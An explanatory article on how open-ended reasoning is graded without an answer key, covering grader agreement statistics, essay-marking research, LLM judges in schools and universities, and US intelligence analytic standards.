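# Grading open-ended AI reasoning when there is no answer key

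## What it means to grade reasoning without an answer key

Grading open-ended reasoning means giving a mark to an argument, forecast, plan or piece of advice on a question with no agreed correct answer. Teachers do it with essays, journal referees with research papers, and intelligence agencies with their analysts' reports. Researchers and AI companies now do it with the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone with the answer key can mark a multiple-choice test, but open-ended work needs a grader, either a person or another language model, to read it and judge how good it is. Many claims that an AI system reasons as well as human experts or a rival system rest on such grades.

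### One question, two competent answers

In July 2026 the nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee had to decide whether to raise the UK's main interest rate. Conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. Inflation was 2.6%, above the 2% target but falling, and the economy was weak. All nine members worked from the same staff report, but six voted to hold the rate at 3.75% and three voted to raise it to 4%. The minutes, *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (Bank of England, 2026), include a paragraph from each member explaining their vote.

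The committee members disagreed about the risk of "second-round effects", in which higher energy prices lead workers to seek higher pay and firms to raise other prices, so that inflation outlasts the energy shock. Swati Dhingra voted to hold interest rates, arguing that subdued demand and a loosening labour market made such effects unlikely to grow. She thought a rise would be "disproportionate" and saw value in waiting because the committee would learn more about 2027 pay towards the end of the year. Megan Greene voted to raise rates. She agreed that there was little evidence of second-round effects so far, but expected some to emerge, partly because inflation had been above target for roughly five years. She also cited staff analysis suggesting that guarding against strong effects and then correcting course is less harmful than making the opposite mistake.

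Suppose two AI systems had written those paragraphs and someone had to judge which reasoned better. Using the majority vote as the key would reward agreement with six particular people. Later events do not provide a key either. Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* that the committee voted 8–1 in November to raise the rate to 4%. The rise seems to support Greene, but it is also compatible with Dhingra's argument for waiting and then deciding. Nobody can observe what a rise in July would have done to prices and jobs.

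The marker lacks *ground truth*, an answer or outcome settled independently of the graders that can be used to check a grade. Ground truth can be missing for different reasons, and several of them apply to the rate decision.

Some claims have a correct answer, but checking it takes time and money. Greene's point about the relative cost of the two mistakes rests on staff analysis that another economist could rerun, but a grader with many answers to grade will probably take it on trust. With enough time and money, graders can establish ground truth for at least a sample of answers.

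Some of the missing answer key will arrive later. For example, nobody knew in July how 2027 pay settlements would turn out, but the results will eventually be known. Graders can record their marks now and compare them with events afterwards, though they can do this only for the parts of an answer that made a prediction.

On other points experts may never agree. Alan Taylor, who voted to hold interest rates, emphasised the danger of lasting damage to the labour market, while Catherine Mann, who voted to raise them, emphasised the credibility of the Bank's policy. More data would narrow their disagreement, but part of it is about how much of one harm to accept to avoid another. Two graders can disagree about that without either having made a mistake.

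The same difficulty arises in more routine work. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (Kara and Işık, 2026), three neurosurgeons graded 90 chatbot answers to questions that patients ask after spinal surgery, without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. The researchers built no answer key because no single guideline covers all the advice and surgeons' practices vary. One surgeon gave an answer about wound discharge 2 out of 4 for both accuracy and patient safety, while the other two gave it 3 or 4. The first surgeon may have been too harsh, or the other two may have overlooked a problem, but the average, which stayed at 3 or above, does not show which.

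### Construct, reliability and validity

The vocabulary for thinking about such grades comes from educational and psychological testing, where the American Educational Research Association and two other organizations have jointly published *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966.

A *construct* is the quality that a grade should measure. For the two interest-rate answers, it could be the soundness of the reasoning, the accuracy of the forecast, or the usefulness of the advice to someone who has to vote tomorrow. An answer can have one of these qualities and lack another, as when a sound argument leads to a wrong forecast. A grader told only to "rate the quality" has to pick one, and the next grader may pick another.

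*Reliability* is how closely the grades would repeat with other graders, tasks or occasions. Studies seldom measure all of these. Kara and Işık had every surgeon grade every answer, which shows how much marks vary from surgeon to surgeon. They asked each chatbot each question only once, so their data cannot show how much a second answer would have differed from the first.

*Validity* is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from the grades. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick stressed that validity is a property of the meaning people give the scores, not of the test itself. The same grades can therefore support one conclusion but not another. For example, Kara and Işık's prompt told the chatbots to mention any warning signs and to advise when to seek medical help. High marks for patient safety are decent evidence that the chatbots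 can give such warnings on request but, as the researchers point out, weak evidence that they would give them to a patient who asked a question without those instructions.

Messick named two main threats to validity. One is construct-irrelevant variance, or in plainer words an *irrelevant influence*, which is a feature that affects the grade but isn't part of the construct. If a test of subject knowledge uses difficult prose, weak readers lose marks on material they know. An irrelevant influence can also raise a grade, as when a candidate in a reading test already knows the passage. With AI answers, the obvious possibilities are length, fluency and a confident tone. The other threat is construct underrepresentation, or *missing content*, which means that the grading leaves out part of the construct. A marking scheme for the rate decision might give points for discussing wages, energy prices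 and demand, but none for weighing the consequences of being wrong, on which much of Greene's case depends.

Messick thought that both threats operate in every assessment, and that people can reasonably dispute what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might distort scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power". Clear writing in a policy analysis is ambiguous in the same way, so whoever designs the grading has to decide whether it counts and defend that decision.

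Agreement among graders does not prove that the grades are right. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains why by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. Random errors reduce reliability, and repeating the grading exposes them because they change each time. Systematic errors reduce validity, and they come out the same way each time. If two graders both reward length, they will agree with each other, and the more consistently they reward it, the more closely they will agree. Messick uses the phrase "excess reliable variance" in describing irrelevant influences. Adding another grader with the same bias would make the average grade steadier but no more accurate.

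Poor reliability is still a problem, because grades that are mostly noise cannot support much of a conclusion. But researchers can sacrifice too much to get graders to agree. Suppose graders follow a *rubric*, the written instructions for assigning grades, that has them count how many of five economic indicators an answer mentions. They will agree almost perfectly, but they will no longer be grading the reasoning.

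### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It flatters graders who pass nearly everything, because they will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share that chance would produce if each grader kept the same pass rate but handed out the passes at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Take two graders who each pass 80 of 100 answers and who agree on 74:

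| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Grader A fails | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

By chance, both graders would pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. It is low because the graders barely agree on which answers are bad. The table shows that grader B failed only 7 of the 20 answers that grader A failed, when failing answers at random at the same rate would have matched about 4.

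Kappa also depends on how many answers each grader passes. If each grader had passed 50 answers, with the same 74 agreements, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.48. Kappas from studies with different pass rates are therefore hard to compare. The labels researchers often give to ranges of kappa ("fair", "moderate", "substantial") are conventions with little justification.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On the hundred answers above, it also comes to 0.19. Its advantages are that it handles any number of graders, allows for answers that some graders skipped, and can take account of how far apart two grades are. On a five-point scale with squared differences, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 unit of disagreement and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Social scientists commonly rely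 on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. The minimum should be higher when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the answers. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* describes a version in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the answer, an effect of the grader (some are harsher) and a remainder. For a single grader, the ICC is the variance due to answers divided by the sum of the variances due to answers, graders and the remainder. When a panel averages its scores, the grader and remainder variances are divided by the number of graders, so the ICC goes up.

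Averaging scores across a panel can make them much more reliable. Kara and Işık report an ICC for overall quality of 0.524 for a single surgeon and 0.768 for the average of three. For relevance, the figures are 0.154 and 0.353, and by the same arithmetic a relevance score would need about 17 surgeons to reach 0.75. A panel's ICC describes the reliability of its average score, so it overstates the reliability of later grading by one person. A low ICC doesn't necessarily mean the graders were careless. The single-surgeon ICC for accuracy was 0.250, but 207 of the 270 individual accuracy marks were the maximum of 4. Because the answers received such similar marks, small disagreements between surgeons made up much of the variation.

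An ICC can also measure either consistency or absolute agreement. Suppose one grader scores five answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and another scores the same answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Both rank the answers in the same order, but the second grader is always one point harsher. The consistency ICC leaves out this constant difference and is 1, while the ICC for absolute agreement includes it and is 0.83. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains, for ratings of attractiveness and similar traits, that consistency may be enough for a researcher who only wants to pick the highest and lowest. Anyone who applies a fixed cut-off needs absolute agreement, because with a pass mark of 6 the first grader passes four answers and the second passes three. Consistency may therefore be enough for ranking two AI models, but not for deciding whether a model has crossed a set threshold.

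### Asking for the grade

Results depend on what the grader has to produce. An *overall score* is quick, but each grader weighs the strengths and weaknesses privately. A *score per criterion* marks parts of the construct separately, such as the use of evidence or the treatment of uncertainty. This makes it easier to see where two graders disagree, but someone has to choose the criteria and their weights, and anything left off the list goes unmarked. The separate marks may also be less reliable than their total. In Kara and Işık's study, quality was the sum of four criteria. The single-surgeon ICC was 0.524 for the sum and no higher than 0.33 for any one criterion.

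In a *pairwise comparison*, the grader decides which of two answers is better. A harsh grader and a lenient one can both do this without sharing a scale. But the verdict doesn't show whether either answer is good, and the work grows quickly, because comparing every answer with every other takes 45 comparisons for 10 answers and 190 for 20. Researchers usually report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that one source of answers wins, which depends on how they count ties. With 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, the win rate is 40% of all comparisons, 55% if a tie counts as half a win, and 57% if ties are excluded.

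An *LLM judge* is a large language model that does the grading. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used the name "LLM-as-a-judge" for the practice and described judges that score a single answer, compare two, or grade with a reference solution. The judge's instructions are written in ordinary language. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model to act as an expert evaluator and rate a response to a question from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", giving a step-by-step analysis and then a whole number. The prompt doesn't include weights for combining the three qualities into one rating, so it is unclear how a clear but inaccurate answer should score.

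Comparisons need an extra precaution, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order reversed, counting a win only when the same answer won both times and a tie otherwise. They also found that adding three worked examples of good judgments to the prompt made GPT-4, a leading model at the time, more consistent. On pairs of very similar answers, the share of its verdicts that stayed the same when the order was reversed rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. But they warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

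Some prompts include a *reference answer*, an example of good work for the judge to compare with. On an open-ended question, a judge can easily mistake this example for an answer key. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) describes a judge called Themis, whose prompt includes a warning that the reference "may not be the only possible one" and only illustrates an answer at the fourth of five levels. Without such a warning, a judge given Dhingra's paragraph as its reference might well mark Greene down for reaching the other conclusion. Themis scores each criterion from 1 to 5 and combines the scores into a weighted total.

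Small changes in wording can change what is being measured. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that tested how LLM judges rate "fluency" in SummEval, a collection of news summaries. One paper reused the human graders' definition but confused it with "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another used its own definition, and the third gave none. The humans had rated five summaries side by side, while the LLM judges scored them singly or in pairs, on scales that went as high as 100. When a judge's scores match the human scores under those conditions, it is hard to tell which quality both are measuring.

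The safety of AI systems depends on such details because developers use LLM judges in training as well as in testing. Chehbouni and colleagues list safety alignment, the effort to make models behave safely, among the main uses of LLM judges. If a judge gives higher marks to confident prose, training with it will teach a model to write confidently. Graded open-ended work may also be the main evidence a developer has on whether a model could help someone plan serious harm, or on whether to trust the model's own analysis of a safety problem. Marks that are too low would hide a dangerous ability in the first case, and marks that are too high would lead people to rely on flawed work in the second.

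## Examination essays: separating the writer, the marker and the question

Examiners had to grade without an answer key long before AI developers did. A mark on an essay depends on how well the candidate writes, who marks it and which question the candidate got, and a single mark does not show how much each of these contributed. Researchers at testing organisations have worked on ways to separate these effects since at least 1950, and the same methods apply when the candidate is an AI model.

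### Fifty-three readers and no rubric

The classic study of disagreement between markers is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. It collected grades on 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The 53 readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They chose from nine grades and had no shared rubric, because the researchers wanted to see the differences of opinion that a rubric would have suppressed.

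Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. A paper with seven different grades must have at least one from the top three and one from the bottom three. These figures overstate the disagreement, since 53 readers will give almost any paper a few odd grades even if most of them agree. The correlations between readers are better evidence. The median was 0.31, which means that one reader's grades typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in another's. The readers disagreed about which papers were better, and differences in harshness can't explain the low correlations, because a correlation doesn't change when one reader grades every paper lower by the same amount.

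More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to a single reader. To find patterns in the rest, Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together from paper to paper. A smaller ETS study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), had found three weak groups among 20 readers of 38 essays but could not rule out chance. The 1961 study found a substantial core of agreement on general merit and, beyond that, five "schools of thought". *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the five qualities that came out of the readers' grades and comments as ideas, organisation, wording, mechanics and "flavor", which is roughly the writer's personal style.

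The readers' standards did not divide neatly by profession. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so a panel of one lawyer, one scientist and one editor would not necessarily cover the range of standards. Averaging many readers' grades would hide their disagreement without resolving it. If 0.31 is typical, the average grade from 53 such readers would have a reliability of about 0.96, but it would still mix five standards in proportions that depend on whom the researchers happened to recruit.

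### What training and rubrics changed

Examining bodies commonly deal with such disagreement by training markers on sample essays and giving them a shared standard. Markers can then agree without anyone knowing what their agreement is based on. Thompson noted in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality* that English teachers could agree consistently when they sorted papers quickly by general impression, but researchers did not know which qualities decided the sorting.

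Diederich wanted to make those qualities explicit. From the five factors, he built a marking scale with eight criteria, each worth up to five points. The marker weighted the points and added them up. Researchers used the scale widely for more than two decades. Critics later blamed the 1961 study for a long line of rubrics that narrowed what teachers value in writing. One of them, Bob Broad, charged that it "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. Haswell had once made a similar criticism, but came to think it unfair after reading Diederich's unpublished papers. Diederich despised school grades, and he meant the scale to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their differences, not to reduce a paper to a single score.

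The defence is convincing about Diederich's intentions, but the critics have a point about the effect of fixed weights. If the weights favour ideas over wording, a reader who cares most about wording will give nearly the same total as one who cares most about ideas. The correlation between their totals will rise because the person who set the weights has decided which quality counts more, not because the readers have come to agree. Someone who sees only the higher correlation cannot tell which of these caused it.

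Some differences between markers persist even with set criteria. Eckes's *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* found that markers in a German examination for foreign learners differed strongly in severity, although each was fairly consistent overall.

### More markers or more questions?

The ICC measures how reliably graders score a particular answer. But an examiner usually wants to know how good the writer is, and one answer may be a poor guide to that. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, extends the calculation to several sources of error at once.

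The researcher starts with a trial in which every writer answers every question and every marker marks every answer. Each mark is then the sum of an overall average, several effects and a remainder. Some effects come from the writer, the marker or the question alone, because some writers are better, some markers are harsher and some questions are harder. Other effects come from combinations of two of these. A marker may particularly like one writer's style, a writer may know much more about one topic than another, and a marker may be unusually strict on one question. The remainder is whatever the researcher cannot assign to any of these effects.

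Next, the researcher estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each source. These amounts are the *variance components*. If all writers face the same markers and questions, a harsh marker or a hard question lowers everyone's marks equally and does not affect the ranking. Four components then matter. In this invented example they add up to 1:

- writer: 0.40
- writer by marker: 0.05
- writer by question: 0.30
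- remainder: 0.25

The writer component is what the examiner wants to measure, and the other three are error. Averaging over more markers shrinks the writer-by-marker component, averaging over more questions shrinks the writer-by-question component, and both shrink the remainder. With *m* markers and *q* questions:

reliability = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05/*m* + 0.30/*q* + 0.25/(*m* × *q*))

With one marker and one question, the denominator is 1 and the reliability is 0.40. If four markers read the same answer, the denominator falls to 0.40 + 0.0125 + 0.30 + 0.0625 = 0.775 and the reliability rises to 0.52. If one marker reads answers to four questions, the denominator falls to 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.0625 = 0.5875 and the reliability rises to 0.68.

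| Markers | Questions | Readings per writer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.80 |

The three middle rows require the same amount of marking, but extra questions help much more than extra markers. With only one question, even unlimited markers could not raise reliability above 0.57, because they would all be reading the same answer, on a topic that may or may not suit the writer. Having four markers take one question each, instead of one marker reading all four answers, raises reliability from 0.68 to 0.73 with no extra marking.

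Adding questions helps more than adding markers here because the writer-by-question component is much larger than the writer-by-marker component. If the sizes of the two components were swapped, four markers would give 0.68 and four questions 0.52. An examiner therefore has to run the trial before deciding whether to spend money on more questions or more markers.

Markers can agree closely even when these problems are present. ETS researchers distinguished early on between *reading reliability*, which is consistency across readers of the same essays, and *score reliability*, which is consistency across both readers and essays. Coffman (1966), in *On the Validity of Essay Tests of Achievement*, estimated the two separately, and *The Direct Assessment of Writing Skill* (1983), an ETS review, treated inconsistent readers and the choice of topics as different sources of error. In the example,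 a second panel of four markers reading the same answers would reproduce the first panel's scores with a reliability of 0.90, but the reliability for the writer's ability is 0.52. Reporting only the 0.90 would be accurate about the answers but would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know about the writers.

This applies directly to tests of AI models, where expert graders are expensive and researchers are tempted to have several of them read a small set of answers. If ten experts agree closely about a model's answers to five questions, their grades are good evidence about those answers but weaker evidence about how the model would answer other questions. A model may also answer the same question differently when asked again, so researchers who collect one answer per question cannot tell a weakness on the topic from one unlucky answer.

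### Correcting for harsh markers

Marker severity drops out of the ranking only if everyone has the same markers. In a large examination one marker may read a few hundred scripts out of many thousands, and a candidate with a harsh marker loses out. The many-facet Rasch model, for which Eckes (2009), in *Many-facet Rasch measurement*, provides an introduction, estimates each marker's severity and adjusts for it. Its usual form is

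ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the marker gives grade *k*, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the grade just below. B is the writer's ability, D is the difficulty of the question, C is the severity of the marker, and Fₖ is the difficulty of the step from grade *k*−1 to grade *k*. All four are on the same scale, so one more unit of severity has the same effect on the mark as one less unit of ability.

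Suppose a writer has an ability of 1, and the question difficulty and the step up to grade 4 are both 0. With a harsh marker (severity 0.5), the right-hand side is 0.5 and the writer has a 62% chance of getting a 4 rather than a 3. With a lenient marker (severity −0.5), the right-hand side is 1.5 and the chance is 82%. Once the model has estimated both severities, it can calculate the mark the writer would have received from a marker of average severity.

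Severity is a single number for each marker, so correcting for it would have done little to reconcile the 1961 readers' marks, whose low correlations came from the readers valuing different things. A marker who is harsh on plain prose and generous to colourful prose may have an average severity of zero. The model's fit statistics can flag such a marker as erratic, but if every marker shares the same taste for colourful prose, their marks will fit the model well.

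The model also needs markers to score some of the same scripts. Suppose marker A gives one class an average of 60 and marker B gives another class an average of 66. Marker B may be more lenient or may have the better class, and the examiner cannot tell which from the marks alone. The examiner needs a *linking design*, in which markers share enough scripts that each is connected to every other, directly or through other markers. One option is a linkage set, a batch of answers that most or all markers score. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a large set that covers the full range of scores. It also found that markers are better connected when two people score each response than when one person and an automated scorer do. This is a reason not to rely on an LLM judge as the only link between human graders.

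A 2026 pilot in 14 English secondary schools used the same idea for practice examinations. No More Marking (2026), a company that sells writing assessments to schools, first had AI judges rank each school's scripts separately. This gave every school marks from 0 to 40, so the best script in each school got 40 however good it was. The company then had the AI judges compare 20% of the scripts from every school directly with each other, which put all the schools on one scale. On that scale, one school's marks might run from 4 to 39 and a weaker school's from 0 to 36.

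### Automated scorers that people could fool

Software for marking essays long predates language models. Early programs measured features such as variety of vocabulary and combined them in a simple formula, and later ones used neural networks. Both kinds generally agreed well with human markers, often about as well as the markers agreed with each other, but they were easy to fool. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reviews studies going back to 2002 in which people raised their scores by repeating sentences or whole paragraphs, or by inserting phrases such as "on the other hand". Ravindran and Choi (2025) found that even a modern neural network scored essays an average of 0.93 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 6, when their full text was repeated.

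A scorer can match human marks and still fail this way because of how it learns. In ordinary examinations, candidates with more to say tend to write more, so a program that rewards length will agree with markers who reward content. Agreement on ordinary essays therefore can't show which of the two the program rewards. To find out, someone has to write or construct essays whose length doesn't reflect how much they say.

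Such tests are particularly useful when there is no answer key, because we can know that pasting an essay in twice should not improve its mark without knowing what mark it deserves. Walsh and Ivan ran a series of them on a scoring system built around LLMs. The examination presents students with a difficult situation, such as two friends clashing over how to run a group project, and asks what they would do or what the people involved should have done. It measures skills such as collaboration, so spelling and style should not affect the score. An LLM checks each answer for relevant features, and a conventional statistical formula turns them into a score from 1 to 5. The formula was derived from 26,571 answers marked by trained raters, and the system performed about as well as the raters.

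Walsh and Ivan took 545 answers, spread across the range of scores, altered them and scored them again:

| Answer | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Sentence added naming the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Situation restated | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |
| Paired with a different question on the same skill | 54 | 2.38 |
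| Paired with a question on a different skill | 54 | 1.69 |

Padding did not raise scores, and repetition lowered them slightly. Style had little effect. When an LLM rewrote one answer in the language of a young child, the score stayed at 4.6. Randomly changing 30% of the characters, which leaves a text barely legible, lowered the average score only to 2.98. Human markers may be swayed more by surface errors, since earlier research found that they gave markedly different scores to texts with and without spelling errors.

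This is good evidence that an LLM-based scorer need not reward length. The design probably explains part of the result, because the LLM looks for specific features and a formula weights them. An LLM judge that simply gives an overall score might behave differently. The study covers one system and one test, and both researchers work for the company that administers the test.

The figures for off-topic answers are less reassuring than Walsh and Ivan suggest. An answer to the wrong question kept about two-thirds of its points above the minimum if both questions tested the same skill. A student who memorised a good general answer about collaboration could probably do reasonably well without thinking about the situation. The effect of the stock sentence also suggests this, although it was small and the test should arguably reward a respectful approach. The researchers also made the same few changes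 to every answer, which is a weaker test than letting someone try many versions and keep whichever scored best.

### AI judges of pupils' writing

No More Marking has the largest published body of results on AI judges in schools. Its main method is comparative judgement, in which a statistical model of the Bradley-Terry type turns many pairwise comparisons into a scale. Schools Week reported that in a 2025 trial with 5,251 pupils, the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. A later round covered about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils in Years 7 to 9. According to No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, the AI judges agreed with 83% of 133,983 teachers' decisions. Half of the disagreements were over pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700.

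Christodoulou and Wheadon, two of the company's leaders, report in an April 2026 post, *The black box of AI assessment*, that teachers agree with each other about 85% of the time. Since random choices would agree half the time, 85% corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 and 83% to 0.66, so the AI judges come close to the human level, at least on these pairs. Agreement depends on the pairs, though, because any competent judge can choose between a very good piece and a very weak one. On history essays, where subject knowledge matters too, agreement fell to 77%, or a kappa of 0.54.

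Comparing results across separate occasions is more informative, by the reasoning of generalizability theory, because a judge's mistake about one piece of writing does not carry over to another. About 23,000 pupils took a writing assessment in Year 2, judged only by humans, and another eight months later in Year 3, when some schools used AI judges and others did not. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports high correlations between the two occasions for both groups. When the company had earlier asked the AI to mark each piece directly, the correlation was only 0.5, against more than 0.7 for human comparative judgement. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to direct marks. However, the high correlations could still partly reflect an irrelevant influence such as length, since a child who writes at length in February probably still does so in October.

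The two groups of Year 3 schools both averaged 493, but the AI-judged scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 39 against 46. The schools chose their own method, so the groups may have differed to begin with. If the groups were alike, the narrower spread could mean that the AI judges score more consistently, or that they fail to recognise exceptional work.

OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, by university researchers who do not sell a marking service, found a similar pattern in direct marking. It compared the marks of three leading AI models with the official marks on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The models agreed closely with one another, with an ICC of 0.91, but their combined marks agreed much less with the official ones. Weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, ranged from 0.61 at Cambridge to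 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan University. The models gave lower marks than people did to the best essays and higher marks to the worst. Even a perfect marker would do this to some extent, because an essay with a very high official mark has, on average, had some luck with its marker. Luck does not explain why the models also gave higher marks to essays with more words, more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, features that had almost no relation to the official marks. The close agreement among the three models is therefore weak evidence that their marks were right.

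In a smaller study, two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays using seven criteria and gave higher marks on average than human markers did, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). Comparative judgement avoids this bias in the overall level of marks but does not protect against a preference for long sentences.

No More Marking recommends that people make 10% of the judgements, which means that a person sees every piece twice. *Principles of AI use in marking*, from the exams regulator Ofqual, confirms that AI may not be the sole means of deciding a student's mark in England's regulated qualifications. Human judgements also help to catch errors made before the judging. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) acknowledges that the AI that transcribes pupils' handwriting sometimes improves the writing, and the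 judge then credits the pupil for the AI's changes.

Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after each assessment and says most come from human slips, such as pressing the wrong button or being put off by bad handwriting. This is believable, but reviewing disagreements cannot uncover mistakes that people and AI share, and she works for the company selling the service. She also says she has tried to think of ways to get an undeserved top mark from the AI judges and has found none. She and Wheadon list resistance to gaming as work still to be done, along with unusual responses and the effect of AI marking on how teachers teach. The company had assessed nearly half a million pieces of writing by February 2026, and it could begin testing resistance to gaming by pasting a few hundred of them in twice.

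## Intelligence reports: rating the reasoning before events are known

Governments act on intelligence reports, so it matters more whether a report is true than whether an exam essay's conclusion is. But agencies usually have to judge a report before anyone can know. It may take years to learn whether a forecast about a foreign leader's plans was right, and the other country may keep the facts secret. A warning can also lead a government to prevent the event, which makes a good report look like a false alarm.

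Luck also makes it harder to judge analysts by their results. Suppose one analyst correctly gives each event a 70% chance, while another always says 50%. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The second analyst always scores 0.25. The first scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so the better analyst gets the worse score on 30% of events. Even after 25 independent events, the better analyst would still have a worse average score about one time in ten.

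Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, list other reasons people have given for not scoring analysts' accuracy: every intelligence question is unique, analysts would have to state their probabilities as numbers, and scoring would cost too much. Marcoci and his colleagues think researchers can overcome these obstacles at least in part, but in the meantime agencies grade the reasoning.

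### From a directive to a rating scale

The United States set standards for intelligence analysis after two failures. Its agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was badly wrong. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring proper standards of analysis and someone to check that reports met them. The job went to the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the agencies' public website, the ODNI established its standards in 2007 and approved revised versions in 2015 and 2023.

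The standards appear in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, under which a report should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods
2. express and explain uncertainty
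3. separate information from assumptions and judgments
4. analyse alternatives
5. be relevant to its readers and address implications
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain how its judgments differ from earlier ones, or agree with them
8. make accurate judgments
9. use visual material where appropriate.

Analysts who express a probability in words must choose from a fixed list, in which "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. They must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because likelihood is about the event and confidence is about the basis for the judgment. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads.

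The directive defines accuracy, its eighth standard, as making the best judgments possible with the information available, so applying the standard doesn't require ground truth. Analysts should not avoid hard questions for fear of being wrong, and they should write clearly enough for someone to check their judgments later.

The ODNI turned the nine standards into a rubric for its evaluators. The 26-page document is not public, but van Gelder (2019) describes it in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*. Evaluators rate a report on each standard as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3), and add written comments. The accuracy standard instead uses the levels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how the report states its judgment, not whether the judgment is true. Two raters agree on an evaluation and a third checks it.

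Van Gelder, whose research group at the University of Melbourne studied the scale, did not know whether the ODNI adds the ratings into a total. If it does, a report with excellent marks on seven of the numbered standards and a zero for logic would score 21 out of 24. Multiplying the ratings would give that report a zero, but it would also give a zero to a well-argued report without charts. Van Gelder finds it more compelling to set rules, such as requiring excellent logic and at least good marks elsewhere for an overall "excellent", although someone then has to defend those rules.

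### How far raters agree

In a 2018 paper, Marcoci and colleagues tested simple totals and a set of rules. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduates had about half an hour to study a slightly simplified version of the scale before rating 27 reports, with three raters per report. The reliability of the three raters' combined verdict was 0.29 with totals and about zero with rules. In the second experiment, 36 other postgraduates first spent 45 minutes in small groups, agreeing on ratings for a practice report. Reliability was 0.61 with totals and 0.49 with rules.

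Training probably helped, but the experiment exaggerates how much. For the second round, the researchers chose 13 reports on which the first raters had agreed least, and agreement on those would probably have improved without training. People who had trained together also rated the same report. If a group had settled on a harsh reading of the standards, its report received three low marks, which were counted as a real difference between reports. The figure of 0.61 is based on only ten reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.89.

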